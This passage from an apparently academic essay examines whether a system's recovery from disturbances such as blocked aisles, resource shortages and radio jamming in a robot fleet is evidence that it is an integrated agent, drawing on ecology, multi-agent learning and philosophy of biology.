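The baseline record also has to be long enough to show how function varies without a disturbance, assuming the system has a steady normal level at all. In the simulation with twelve agents, another group, which shared warnings of change as well as statistics, raised false alarms before the rewards had changed. Each false alarm cut the group's reward by about 10 to 25 percent for 40 to 50 steps. If such a dip happened to follow a disturbance, an experimenter could easily mistake it for a loss caused by the disturbance and a recovery from it.

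### Overshoot and moving baselines

Function can also overshoot its normal level as it recovers. Once the robots have found a way round the pallet, they might deliver 125 parcels an hour for a while to catch up on delayed orders. Engineers measure this as percent overshoot, the peak minus the steady value, divided by the steady value, which here is 25 percent. A fleet delivering 125 parcels an hour is outside the recovery band, so this period still counts towards recovery time. Portland State University notes that a fast response typically brings a large overshoot and a small margin of stability. In the extreme case, each swing is wider than the last, as with the patients whose hands spilled the water in Rosenblueth and colleagues' account. Such a system passes through the band on every swing, so the holding period has to be longer than each passage to avoid counting one as a recovery.

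Whether overshoot should count against a system depends on the function. Too high a body temperature is dangerous, but a warehouse owner may welcome extra deliveries. An experimenter who doesn't mind overshoot can drop the upper edge of the band, but should decide this before the test.

Overshoot also affects the accumulated loss, because 50 missing parcels and 50 extra ones cancel out, even if the fleet behaved abnormally for hours. Todman and colleagues had a related problem with soils that settled at a new level, since the curve could cross the old level and the areas on either side would cancel. They calculated the area as if function had returned to where it started. For the warehouse, reporting the shortfall and the excess separately is simpler.

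Normal function may itself change during the test. Suppose the pallet falls at five in the afternoon, and orders always drop in the evening, so that an undisturbed fleet would deliver only 70 parcels an hour by seven. A disturbed fleet that delivers 66 at seven is far below the old baseline of 100 but within 6 percent of its normal rate for that hour. The test should therefore compare the fleet with an undisturbed control, either a similar fleet or the same fleet on comparable days. If C(t) is the control's function at time t, the condition for recovery becomes |F(t) − C(t)| ≤ 0.1·C(t). Using a control also avoids counting a fleet as recovered too soon. If orders were rising and the control had reached 140, a fleet back at 95 would be within 10 percent of the old baseline but still far below normal.

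A grassland experiment in *Soil multifunctionality and drought resistance are determined by plant structural traits* used control plots to measure recovery. Researchers put rain shelters over some plots to create a drought and removed them in July. They compared these plots with unsheltered ones in July to measure resistance, and again in September to measure recovery. This comparison kept seasonal changes that affected every plot from being counted as recovery from the drought.

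### Runs that never recover

When a run ends before function has returned, the experimenter knows only that the recovery time is longer than the observation. Statisticians call such a value censored. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication* assigns an infinite recovery time to a system that never recovers. Chen and colleagues use the time left in the record, so a run that never recovered gets the same value as one that recovered at the last moment.

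Leaving these runs out makes a system look better than it is. Suppose an experimenter disturbs the fleet ten times and watches for an hour each time. Seven runs recover, after 12, 15, 18, 20, 24, 30 and 35 minutes, and three do not. The average of the seven is 22 minutes. Entering 60 minutes for each of the other three raises the average to 33.4 minutes, which is still too low because those runs would have taken longer than an hour. The median of all ten runs, 27 minutes, and the share that recovered within half an hour, 60 percent, are the same however long those three would have taken.

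Leaf and Adams (2022) use a measure of this second kind in *Measuring Resilience in Collective Robotic Algorithms*. Their "resilience power" is the probability that a group reaches its goal before a deadline, compared with the same probability in undisturbed runs. Groups of 100 to 500 robots had to agree on the best of four sites, and the disturbance removed a quarter or half of the robots partway through. In the hardest layout, where the best site was the farthest away, one algorithm chose correctly in at most 8 percent of undisturbed runs. After the disturbance, its resilience power was 0 to 3 percentage points above that baseline, so the algorithm counted as resilient even though it almost always failed. Because a group that rarely succeeds has little performance to lose, the results should also include its normal level of function.

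Forests take so long to recover that censoring is hard to avoid. Metz and colleagues had no regrowing plot older than 38 years, so 45 of their 98 predicted recovery times relied on extending the fitted curve beyond the data. For slow groups, they consider the percentage recovered after 30 years a more robust measure. In three cases the model predicted more than 300 years, but the farmed and old-growth plots overlapped so much that the researchers attributed the result to scatter and set those recovery times to zero for their statistical tests. Whether these cases counted as taking over three centuries to recover or as having no loss at all therefore depended on a judgement about noise.

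A very slow return can also mean that a system is close to a tipping point, where a small further change in conditions would make its normal state disappear. The return rate falls towards zero as the system approaches this point, an effect known as critical slowing down. A simple model is dx/dt = a − x², where x is the state of the system and a represents its conditions. When a is positive, x has a stable equilibrium at √a. A small displacement y from this equilibrium changes at a rate of about −2√a·y, so the time constant is 1/(2√a). The time constant is 0.5 when a = 1 and 5 when a = 0.01, and it grows without limit as a approaches zero. When a is negative, the system has no equilibrium.

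Meyer uses critical slowing down to explain why systems that are resilient to repeated shocks tend to be resilient to changing conditions too. Critical slowing down also makes it harder to infer agency from recovery. A fleet of robots may recover quickly when it has plenty of charging points and very slowly when it has barely enough, even though the robots coordinate in the same way. A slow recovery is therefore weak evidence that the parts are poorly integrated, unless the experimenter knows how close the system was to its limits.

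### Recovery of knowledge and recovery of action

*Logic-Driven Semantic Communication* divides recovery into two stages. The disturbance changes some fact about the environment, such as whether the main aisle is open. Shared knowledge has recovered when every agent knows the new fact. This must happen within time α₁ and last for at least β₁. Timing then restarts for the return to optimal action, which has its own limits, α₂ and β₂.

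If the robots take 6 minutes to learn that the aisle is blocked and another 19 to get deliveries back to normal, most of the delay comes after the news has spread, which can't be seen from a single recovery time of 25 minutes. Measuring the two stages separately can therefore help show whether the parts are slow to inform one another or slow to change what they do. Both stages involve a trade-off between speed and durability, because agents that wait for more evidence before revising their beliefs recover later but are less likely to need to revise them again soon.

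The time limits also determine how long an experimenter has to watch. In the simulation, α₁ was 550 steps, α₂ was 174 and β₂ was 436. A run that used all the time allowed would therefore need 1,160 steps after the change, but the simulation ended after 1,100.

The requirement that *every* agent know the new fact can conflict with the 10 percent band. If one robot never uses the main aisle and never hears about the pallet, shared knowledge doesn't recover, even if deliveries are back at 100 an hour. An ant colony might move its trail round an obstacle without any ant knowing that the old path is blocked. The colony's action couldn't count as recovered either, because the clock for action starts only once knowledge has recovered.

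## Which disturbances should a test use?

A recovery time describes how a system responded to one disturbance, and the same system may respond very differently to another. In *Resilience for Goal-Based Agents*, Leaf, Adams and colleagues describe a robot that replans its route when it meets a new obstacle but may fail when its sensors are noisy, because it can't tell where the obstacles are. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) exposed teams of trained artificial agents to 13 kinds of disturbance. Teams that coped with noise in every member's actions could still fail when noise affected what a single member observed. A test of agency therefore needs more than one disturbance, and the recovery criterion includes three kinds.

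### Environment, resources and communication

An environmental disturbance changes what the system's actions achieve. Once the pallet blocks the main aisle, driving down it no longer takes a robot to the loading bay, so the fleet has to find another way there. A recovery is trivial if the system can make it without changing how it acts. For instance, robots that always bounce off obstacles in random directions will eventually drift into the side aisles. The experimenter can set the strength of the disturbance by choosing how much longer the shortest open route makes a trip.

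The disturbance also has to leave a route open. Leaf and colleagues describe a robot in a maze where obstacles can block the direct routes to both exits and a door can open to give a way round. When both direct routes are blocked and the door is open, a robot that plans the shortest path with limited memory never gets out, while one that explores corridor by corridor gets out in 31 steps. If the door is shut instead, no algorithm can succeed, so the experimenter would learn nothing about the robot from its failure.

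A resource disturbance reduces the supply of something the system needs. To recover, the system has to use less or share what remains more efficiently. Suppose each of the ten robots needs 10 minutes of charging an hour, or 100 minutes in all. Five charging points provide 300 minutes. Switching off three leaves 120, which is enough if the robots spread out their visits. Switching off four leaves 60, so the fleet must cut its power use by 40 percent to keep every robot working. The strength of the disturbance therefore depends on how the remaining supply compares with the need.

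Recovery from a shortage can be trivial too. If the robots all began their shift together, they all come to charge together, and a long queue forms at the two remaining charging points. They leave the queue at different times, so they also come back at different times, and the queue disappears although no robot has changed its behaviour. Full batteries can also delay the loss until after a short test has ended.

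A communication disturbance stops the parts of a system from influencing one another. For example, if the experimenter jams the radio link between robots, they have to coordinate in some other way or divide the work so that they don't need to coordinate. Recovery is trivial if they never relied on the messages.

The share of messages lost is a poor measure of how strong a jamming disturbance is. Jiang and Obst (2026), in *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams*, simulated robots doing tasks on a warehouse grid. They compared ways of communicating less with a reference team in which every robot broadcast everything it knew at every step. Eight robots that announced only which tasks they had claimed or completed used 0.544 percent of the reference traffic, and their success rate stayed within five percentage points of the reference. A jammer could therefore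 destroy over 99 percent of the reference team's traffic and do little harm if those announcements got through. The experimenter should record which messages the jamming removed, as well as how many.

### Pulses and presses

Ecologists distinguish between a pulse, which is a disturbance that ends, and a press, which stays in place. Suppose the experimenter jams the fleet's radio for 20 minutes. Deliveries fall to 70 an hour, then return to 100 five minutes after the jamming stops. The recovery time is 25 minutes, but deliveries may have recovered only because the experimenter switched the jammer off. A fleet that cannot work without radio could produce the same record.

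A pulse can still show whether the system corrects the problems that remain after the disturbance ends. When the radio comes back, half the robots may be on the same errands as the other half, and some will have to turn back. To measure this, the experimenter should start a separate measurement when the disturbance ends. Li and colleagues define resilience this way. They start a team in a disturbed state, remove the disturbance, and add up the rewards from then on. They use "robustness" for performance while the disturbance continues. Success with a pulse doesn't imply success with a press. Some of their teams recovered from many bad starting positions but failed under constant noise, and others worked well under constant noise but couldn't recover from an unusual position.

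A press shows whether the system can find another way while the obstacle remains. Jaggi, Tuljapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Transient dynamics and nonlinear fitness*, explain why this is harder. In their models of plant and animal populations, a press is a small pulse repeated at every time step. In a version with only one quantity, let each pulse lower function by z, and let a share r of any shortfall remain after each step. After a single pulse the shortfall is z, then rz, then r²z, and it shrinks to nothing. Under a press, each new pulse adds to what is left of the earlier ones, so the shortfall grows towards

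z + rz + r²z + … = z/(1 − r).

If z is 6 parcels an hour and r is one half, a single pulse never takes the fleet out of the recovery band, but a press pushes it down to 88 and keeps it there. Because the shortfall in this model only grows under a press, a fleet that leaves the band and returns while the pallet is still in the aisle must have done something the model leaves out, such as changing its routes. This inference is weaker for systems with several interacting quantities, because their function can dip and partly return without any change in how the system responds.

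A press is a limited test because it may make normal function impossible. Even a clear return to normal function doesn't show whether the fleet found the new routes together or each robot found its own.

How long a disturbance must last to count as a press depends on the system. *Fundamentals of Microbial Community Resistance and Resilience* gives the example of a falling tree, which may be a pulse for nearby plants but a press for the microbes in the soil underneath, because microbes have much shorter generations. For the warehouse, an hour is long compared with the time a delivery takes but short compared with the life of a battery.

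### How strong should the disturbance be?

Experimenters need to measure the strength of a disturbance separately from the loss it causes. Otherwise, a system that resists well will seem to have faced a weak disturbance. Shraga, Azran and colleagues (2025), in *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL*, do this by setting a limit on how far the environment may change. Let M be the original environment, M′ the changed one, δ(M, M′) the distance between them, and U the group's performance. A group is C_K-resilient if

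U(M′) ≥ C_K · U(M) for every M′ under consideration with δ(M, M′) ≤ K.

This means the group keeps at least a fraction C_K of its original performance under any change in the environment within distance K. Setting C_K to 0.9 gives the lower edge of the recovery band. The definition has no time limit, so a recovery test would have to add one.

The simplest distance is the smallest number of elementary changes needed to turn one environment into the other. In the warehouse, K = 2 might allow a test to block any two stretches of aisle. But Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2022) warn in *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI*, an earlier version of the same work, that very different environments can be close by this count. A single change that turns a reward into a penalty may alter the agents' behaviour completely. In the warehouse, a pallet across the only door to the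 loading bay counts as one change, the same as a pallet in an unused corner. Their experiments use a finer distance, which compares the rewards and likely next steps in each situation before and after the change.

A guarantee for every environment within K is very demanding, so Shraga and colleagues also define a version that averages over random changes. An average can hide complete failure in one environment. If the fleet delivers 100 parcels an hour in nine layouts and none in the tenth, it averages 90 and passes.

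They give another version for cases where the change lowers the best possible performance. Suppose a perfect fleet could deliver 125 parcels an hour normally and 90 with the aisle blocked. A fleet that delivers 100 normally and 72 with the aisle blocked fails the recovery criterion because its deliveries fall by 28 percent, even though it achieves 80 percent of what is possible in both cases.

A test should use disturbances of more than one strength. As the experimenter blocks more aisles, the fleet should first show no noticeable effect, then a loss followed by full recovery, then only partial recovery, and finally collapse. In the experiments of Shraga and colleagues, groups kept a smaller share of their performance as K rose. *Non-Linear Analysis Indicates Chaotic Dynamics and Reduced Resilience in Model-Based Daphnia Populations* defines "ecological resilience" as the amount of disturbance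 a system can withstand before it moves to a different stable state. Recovery time doesn't measure this. Two fleets may both recover from one blocked aisle in 25 minutes, even though one collapses when a second aisle is blocked and the other can withstand five blocked aisles.

A test can compare recovery from disturbances of different strengths by timing how long the system takes to regain a fixed share of what it lost. *The Impact of Spatial and Temporal Dimensions of Disturbances on Ecosystem Stability* uses 90 percent. In the exponential model, this takes τ·ln 10 however large the loss was, or about 46 minutes for a time constant τ of 20 minutes. If stronger disturbances lengthen this time, the exponential model no longer fits, perhaps because the system is near its limits.

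The same paper keeps the total strength of the damage constant while varying how widely it spreads. In the warehouse, slowing all ten robots by 40 percent removes 40 percent of the fleet's capacity, and so does stopping four of them. Stopping four gives a better chance of seeing compensation, because the six undamaged robots might take over some of the work.

Very mild disturbances may add little to the baseline measurement. Li and colleagues found that teams that cooperated better in normal conditions also tended to withstand mild disturbances and recover from them, but the link weakened as the disturbances grew.

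### Familiar and novel disturbances

Engineers often prepare a system for particular failures. *An Addendum to NeBula (2025)* describes robots that explore difficult terrain. If the four-legged robot falls, it tries a pre-programmed motion that should bring it back to a sitting position. A robot that has been out of contact for a period interrupts its exploration and heads for somewhere with a strong signal. If every recovery action fails, the robot notifies a human supervisor and waits.

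These fallbacks make recovery weaker evidence of agency, because the engineers worked out in advance what would restore function and the robot only has to detect the right trigger. Any collection of machines with the same routine would recover too, whether or not it was an integrated agent. A prepared response doesn't count against agency, though, since people also practise for emergencies.

Novelty comes in degrees. In *Multi-robot coordination for connectivity recovery after unpredictable environment changes (2025)*, changes to the surroundings split a team of robots into groups that can't contact one another. Each group then makes a new plan to restore contact and still complete the team's mission of forming a chain. The programmers supplied a method for replanning, but not the plan for the particular split. Recovering this way is better evidence of flexible behaviour than a fixed motion,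 but weaker than if the team had also found the method.

An experimenter can make a familiar disturbance harder by interfering with the system's fallback. If the robots have instructions to use the east aisle whenever the main one is blocked, the experimenter should block both aisles and leave a longer route open.

### Repeated and combined shocks

The test should repeat the same shock, because a single one can't show whether the system learns. If the fleet recovers from the same fallen pallet in 25 minutes on Monday, 18 on Tuesday and 12 on Wednesday, it may be learning. If the times rise from 25 to 31 to 44 minutes, something may be running down, such as the batteries. Before each new shock, the experimenter should check that the robots have gone back to using the main aisle, because a pallet there won't disturb a fleet that still avoids the aisle.

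Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024) build this into their measurement in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*. Their simulated groups harvest apples that stop growing back if the group eats them all, and the disturbances include newcomers who harvest unsustainably. For each shock, the researchers compare the group's performance with an undisturbed run, both as it falls and as it recovers. The final score rewards improvement from one shock to the next and penalises decline. Reporting the result for each shock as well would show whether a middling score came from steady performance or from a poor start followed by learning.

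Recovery may also decline because the surroundings have changed. *Aquatic ecosystem responds differently to press and pulse nutrient disturbances* reports an experiment that added nutrients to small aquatic ecosystems, either in six pulses or as a press. Resistance to the pulses declined over time, while resistance to the press stayed fairly stable. Resistance to the pulses also fell as phosphorus levels rose, so the ecosystems may still have been affected by earlier pulses when later ones came.

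Combining disturbances can reveal that recovery from one relies on something the other removes. Suppose the pallet alone cuts deliveries to 60 percent of normal at first, and jamming the radio alone cuts them to 80 percent. If the effects were independent and multiplied, both together would cut deliveries to 48 percent. A fall to 30 percent would suggest that the robots use the radio to get around the pallet. The experimenter needs to test each disturbance alone first to calculate the expected figure.

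Results from pulses (brief disturbances) may not hold when a press (a sustained disturbance) is added. *Quantifying resilience of multiple ecosystem services and biodiversity* examined 13 measures of a forest landscape under both conditions. With pulses alone, resistance was related to net change only for timber volume. With pulses and a press combined, the two were positively related for 11 of the 13 measures.

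### What does losing communication test?

Jamming the radio cuts links between the robots that the fleet may need in order to be one agent, whereas a fallen pallet leaves those links intact. Slow recovery usually counts as evidence against agency, but after jamming it can be evidence that the fleet was one agent.

Suppose again that one fleet's robots coordinate by radio, another fleet's robots each follow a private list, and both fleets deliver 100 parcels an hour. When the experimenter jams the radio, the coordinated fleet falls to 60 and takes two hours to get back to 90, while the fleet with private lists stays at 100. The fleet with private lists does better if only function is measured, because its robots had no integration to lose. The coordinated fleet's loss and slow return are evidence that its parts were working together, but they aren't enough to show agency, since an assembly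 line also stops if someone cuts the link between two of its stations.

Finding no loss is also ambiguous. In one of Jiang and Obst's conditions, four robots each had a different capability, so only one robot could do any given task and they didn't need to communicate. With the same decision rules but only two capabilities, two robots could do each task and could duplicate each other's work. Jamming therefore tests integration only if one robot's choice affects what the others should do. Even then, robots may coordinate without radio by watching one another or noticing a gap on a shelf.

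Old messages can also sustain a system's behavior. Honeybees dance to direct nestmates to food, and the angle of the dance on the vertical comb gives the direction relative to the sun. *Dance Communication Affects Consistency, but Not Breadth, of Resource Use* describes turning the hive on its side so that bees can't use gravity as a reference. A directional light gives them a reference again. Comparing colonies with and without useful dances, while keeping all the hives on their sides, separates the effect of losing directions from the effects of turning the hive.

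Many such experiments repeatedly switched colonies between the two conditions and found little benefit from the dance. But Schürch and Grüter (2014), in *Dancing Bees Improve Colony Foraging Success as Long-Term Benefits Outweigh Short-Term Costs*, argue that this design can hide the benefit. A bee that has learned about a good food source may keep visiting it for days, so the colony still benefits after the dances stop giving useful directions. In the paper's simulations, the directions helped in almost all ecological situations. Warehouse robots that received a list of blocked aisles in the morning might similarly work well through an hour of jamming, so the press has to last until that list is out of date.

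Jamming all communication makes some tasks impossible for any team, so failure at those tasks is not evidence against agency. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon (2025)*, which describes software for a team of lunar robots, points out that coordination can't in general be achieved if any message may be lost. Suppose two robots must lift a crate together, and each will start only if it is certain that the other will. One sends a message, but it needs a reply to know that the message arrived. The other then needs confirmation that its reply arrived, and so on without end.

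Recovery can be misleading too, because a system may restore its function by giving up its integration. In *Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking (2025)*, a robot that loses contact with its team tracks targets using only its own equipment, then shares what it learned about danger zones when contact returns. If all ten warehouse robots worked alone like this and deliveries climbed back to 95, the fleet would pass the recovery test while acting as ten separate agents. A fleet that had found a new way to coordinate could show the same recovery in deliveries. An experimenter could distinguish the two by disturbing the fleet again, cutting the remaining links between robots while it recovers, and checking whether it recovers less well.

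## What recovers without being an agent, and which agents fail to recover?

If warehouse robots stop working together and still pass a recovery test, each robot may at least be an agent on its own. Other systems pass even though nothing in them is an agent. One such case shows that recovery is not sufficient for agency.

### Recovery without agency

A ball in a bowl is the easiest example of something that recovers without being an agent. Suppose the ball normally rests 10 centimetres below the rim and counts as recovered once it stays at least 9 centimetres below. If someone pushes it halfway up the side and lets go, gravity and friction bring it back to that range. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, explain that Nagel excluded the ball because it has no internal mechanism with several parts that respond to one another. A homing torpedo does have such a mechanism.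 When the target ship moves, its sound reaches the torpedo from a different angle, and the torpedo's parts interact to turn the rudder until the torpedo is heading for the ship again.

A thermostat meets Nagel's requirement too. When an open window cools the room, a sensor closes a switch that runs a heater until the room is warm again. The temperature recovers through a feedback loop, because the heater changes the temperature that the sensor responds to. Most people would hesitate to call this an agent. In a post on agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, and rank a thermostat below a fish and a fish below a human.

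A regrowing forest is harder to judge because it is made of living things. After farming stops, stumps sprout, wind and animals bring in seeds, and plants that tolerate shade come up under the ones that grew first. The forest returns because each organism grows, reproduces, and changes conditions for its neighbours. Nothing in this process has to compare the forest with its earlier state. Some of the animals may well be agents, but that doesn't make the forest as a whole an agent.

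Now suppose 20 computers run a website. Every ten seconds, a supervising program sends a signal to each computer listed in its settings, and it restarts any that don't reply. An engineer stops six computers, and the site's capacity falls to 70 percent. The program restarts them, and two minutes later capacity is back to normal. The cluster looks more like an agent than a thermostat does, because it repairs itself.

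In *Intentions*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky (1986) discusses a similar program, Builder, which stacks blocks into a tower and rebuilds it whenever someone knocks it down. Minsky points out that Builder only keeps finding blocks and putting them on top of other blocks, though it seems smarter than a rolling ball because it overcomes more complicated obstacles. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, argue that any agency a machine appears to express belongs to the humans who created it. On their view, the cluster isn't an agent, though the people who programmed it are.

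If a technician restarts the computers instead, the recovery comes from outside the system, and an experimenter who notices this won't count it. But a system can also call for outside help. A person with a broken leg who phones an ambulance has clearly acted as an agent, even though surgeons set the bone. A fire alarm connected to the fire station also calls for help, but it is no more an agent than a thermostat is. Knowing who did the repair therefore isn't enough to tell whether the system is an agent.

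### Different means to the same end

One reply is to require that a system try something else when its usual way of recovering fails. Barandiaran and Rama require an agent to compensate for disturbances or use alternative strategies. An experimenter can test for alternatives by blocking the first response. If someone disconnects the heater, an ordinary thermostat keeps its switch closed while the room gets colder, so this requirement excludes it.

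But an engineer could add a second heater that starts whenever the first one fails to warm the room within 20 minutes. The thermostat would then have two means to the same end, but it would hardly be more of an agent. The computer cluster could likewise restart a computer, replace it if that fails, and move its work to another building if the replacement fails too. If the test required more alternatives, an engineer could program those as well.

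### Adapting when actions have new consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter requirement, defining agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a valve would, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

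They show how to test for this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

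and if it goes left, its chance is 0.30. Now the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, which makes p = 0.25. Going right now succeeds 30 percent of the time, and going left 70 percent. A mouse that has enough trials to learn this will start going left. A clockwork mouse that always goes right would have done just as well on the old ice, but it won't switch.

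A change in behaviour could still be a side effect, since the new ice might just hurt the mouse's right foot. To check, the experimenter removes the consequences of the choice, for example by carrying the mouse to a random square whichever way it sets off. If changes to the ice or the cheese no longer affect its choice, the earlier adaptation depended on what the choice achieved. To help identify the goal, the experimenter can also give the mouse cheese at random wherever it ends up. If it then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

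Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built on such experiments correctly identifies every decision and goal under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still identifies the decisions but may also identify some that aren't there.

They imagine changing a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still switch the heater on whenever the room was cold, so it fails the requirement and isn't an agent. Adding a second heater wouldn't help if it also cooled the room. The requirement also excludes the computer cluster, because its supervising program would keep sending the restart command even if the command began to shut computers down for good.

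But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They draw a similar distinction for artificial systems that learn from rewards, where the training process adapts but the policy it produces generally doesn't once training has ended. The thermostat therefore passes the test only if its designers are counted as part of the system, and Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the model includes.

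| System | What produces the return | Does it switch to other means? | Does it adapt if its actions have new effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Gravity and friction | No | No |
| Thermostat | A loop of sensor, switch and heater | Only if it has a backup heater | No, unless its designers count as part of it |
| Regrowing forest | Growth, reproduction and arriving seeds | Partly, since different species may fill the same gap | Perhaps, as its species evolve |
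| Computer cluster | A supervising program | Yes, if its programmers provided them | No, unless its programmers count as part of it |
| System repaired from outside | The repairer | The repairer may | The repairer may |

The forest's result depends on how long the experimenter watches. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a person can adapt to cold at once by putting on a coat, but a species may need many generations to evolve thicker fur. They suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts. Recovery time could measure the speed of adaptation, but only if the disturbance calls for a new policy. A robot with the fixed rule "if this aisle is blocked, take the next one" gets round a fallen pallet without changing its policy. A better test would reverse the robot's steering, so that the command to turn left turns it right, and give it time to learn.

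Some doubtful cases meet even this requirement. Ashby's homeostat seems to, since it found new settings after he reversed its connections. The procedure can also miscount agents. When Kenton and colleagues apply it to a human and a robot that share one goal, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

### Behaviour and internal structure

All these tests examine behaviour, but some theorists reserve the word "agent" for systems whose internal structure includes a model of the world, a way to predict the result of each possible action, and some representation of which outcomes are better. A system can behave like an agent without any of these. For example, a robot that keeps its left side against the wall can find its way through any loop-free maze, even though it has no map or plan.

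In principle, a system could even look up every response in a table. Suppose a warehouse has 20 aisles, each of which may be open or blocked. A table with a route for every combination would need 2²⁰ entries, a little over a million. A robot that used the table could recover as well as one that planned its own routes, and nobody could distinguish the two from their delivery records.

The table doubles with every extra aisle. If the robot's memory is far too small to hold the table and the robot still copes with any combination, it must generate its routes in some more compact way, perhaps by planning or by a simple rule like following the wall. MacDermott and colleagues announce a result that adaptation requires a causal model of the world. This would connect behaviour to one part of the structure, but it wouldn't show that the system also predicts and compares outcomes.

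The robot with the table may well qualify as an agent under the modest definition, which is something that acts towards goals and adjusts to circumstances. Someone who requires internal structure would have to look inside the robot, however well it recovered.

### Are recovering organisms agents?

Biologists and philosophers disagree about which organisms are agents, so they also disagree about which recoveries are counterexamples to the test. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* implies in its title that all organisms are agents. It describes how mechanistic thinking since the 17th century led biologists to drop the idea that organisms are active in their own right.

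James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne reject this approach in *Biological agency* (2025), published in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*. Their target is the claim that every organism has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. Several of their arguments also bear on recovery:

- A tendency to reach or return to a state doesn't make that state a goal. Multicellular organisms tend towards death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, but nobody would call death their goal.
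- Agency doesn't help explain a recovery. Wounds heal through feedback among cells and signalling molecules, which natural selection has tuned. Adding that the body has the goal of healing doesn't predict when healing will fail.
- Switching between responses isn't enough. The bacterium *E. coli* turns on genes for digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. One could call this a choice, but a fluid heated from below can also switch between patterns of flow.
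- Nobody can test whether "the whole organism" causes something, because an experimenter can't change the whole without changing its parts or properties.

The last argument is a problem for the idea that recovery reveals a whole that acts. Jamming a fleet's radio can show that deliveries depend on the links between robots, but it can't isolate the whole fleet as a separate cause. The argument about wounds is a weaker objection, because the recovery criterion uses recovery only as a sign of how the system works. It doesn't claim that agency explains the recovery or that mechanisms can't.

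Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, objects that DiFrisco and Gawne have attacked a broad target, though he agrees that claims as bold as the ones they describe would need strong proof. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a position in between. They hold that the ability to survive and reproduce makes a system only a *candidate* for having goals. To decide whether something is a candidate, they imagine moving it to a random place within its normal surroundings. Most organisms would survive and reproduce for a time, as would many bee and ant colonies. A piece of tissue usually wouldn't, unless someone connected it to a blood supply. So even if skin heals very reliably, any goal-directedness belongs to the animal.

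DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, traditionally used to talk about human behaviour. If he is right, a bacterium that recovers is another system that passes the test without being an agent, but if agency is inherent in living things, the test correctly classifies the bacterium as an agent.

### Agents that fail to recover

Recovery isn't necessary for agency either. A person with a severed spinal cord may never walk again, but still makes decisions and finds new ways to carry them out. This person may never recover if function is measured by distance walked, but may recover with a wheelchair if it is measured by errands completed.

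MacDermott and colleagues don't call a completely paralysed person an agent, because they reserve the word for systems that can act. They also treat agency as relative to the variables in a model. A man whose sprinkler breaks has no agency in a model that includes only his sprinkler and his lawn, but he can still walk round his garden. Similarly, a failure to recover may mean only that the injury removed the one action the experimenter was measuring.

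An agent may also know what to do but lack the resources to recover. A delivery company that loses half its vans and has no savings might give the remaining vans the best possible routes and still deliver only 60 percent of its parcels. MacDermott and colleagues mention a common measure of performance called regret, which is the gap between what an agent achieves and the best it could have achieved. The company's regret is zero, although its deliveries never return to within 10 percent of normal.

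It is hard to choose a baseline for dormant animals. If function is measured by food gathered, a hibernating hedgehog's winter baseline is zero, and no disturbance can lower it. Against a summer baseline, the hedgehog seems to collapse in autumn and take months to recover. But hibernation is how it survives the food shortage, so the test would count a successful response as a failure.

Finally, a competent agent may be unable to repair itself. A satellite navigation system finds a new route within seconds when the driver misses a turn, but it does nothing about a cracked aerial, so whether it passes a recovery test depends on what the test disturbs. MacDermott and colleagues describe such systems as somewhat goal-directed, although the systems have no drive to preserve themselves.

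A failure to recover therefore counts against agency only if the system had the ability and resources to recover and still had the goal that the measure of function represents.

### How much should a recovery change our minds?

Because recovery is neither necessary nor sufficient, it can only make agency more or less probable. Let A mean that a system is an integrated agent and R that it recovers. Bayes' rule gives the probability of agency after a recovery:

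P(A | R) = P(R | A)·P(A) / [P(R | A)·P(A) + P(R | not A)·P(not A)].

The following figures are invented. Suppose 20 percent of the systems under test are agents, and that 90 percent of agents and 50 percent of non-agents recover. The result is

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.58 = 0.31.

Out of 100 systems, 18 agents and 40 non-agents would pass, so most of the systems that recovered would not be agents. If 18 agents but only 4 non-agents (5 percent) passed a stricter test, the probability that a system that passes is an agent would rise from 0.31 to 18/22, or 0.82. Making the test easier for agents would help much less. Even if every agent passed, the probability would be only 0.33 as long as half of the non-agents passed too.

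A failure can also be informative. With the original figures, 2 agents and 40 non-agents fail, so a system that fails has about a 5 percent chance of being an agent. But if injuries and shortages kept half of the agents from recovering, 10 agents and 40 non-agents would fail, and the chance would be 20 percent, the same as before the test.

Repeating a weak test helps only if the results are independent. With the original figures, each recovery multiplies the odds of agency by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Five independent recoveries would multiply them by about 19, slightly more than the 18 from passing the strict test once. But a thermostat that recovers from one open window will almost certainly recover from the next four, so five such recoveries are little more evidence of agency than one.

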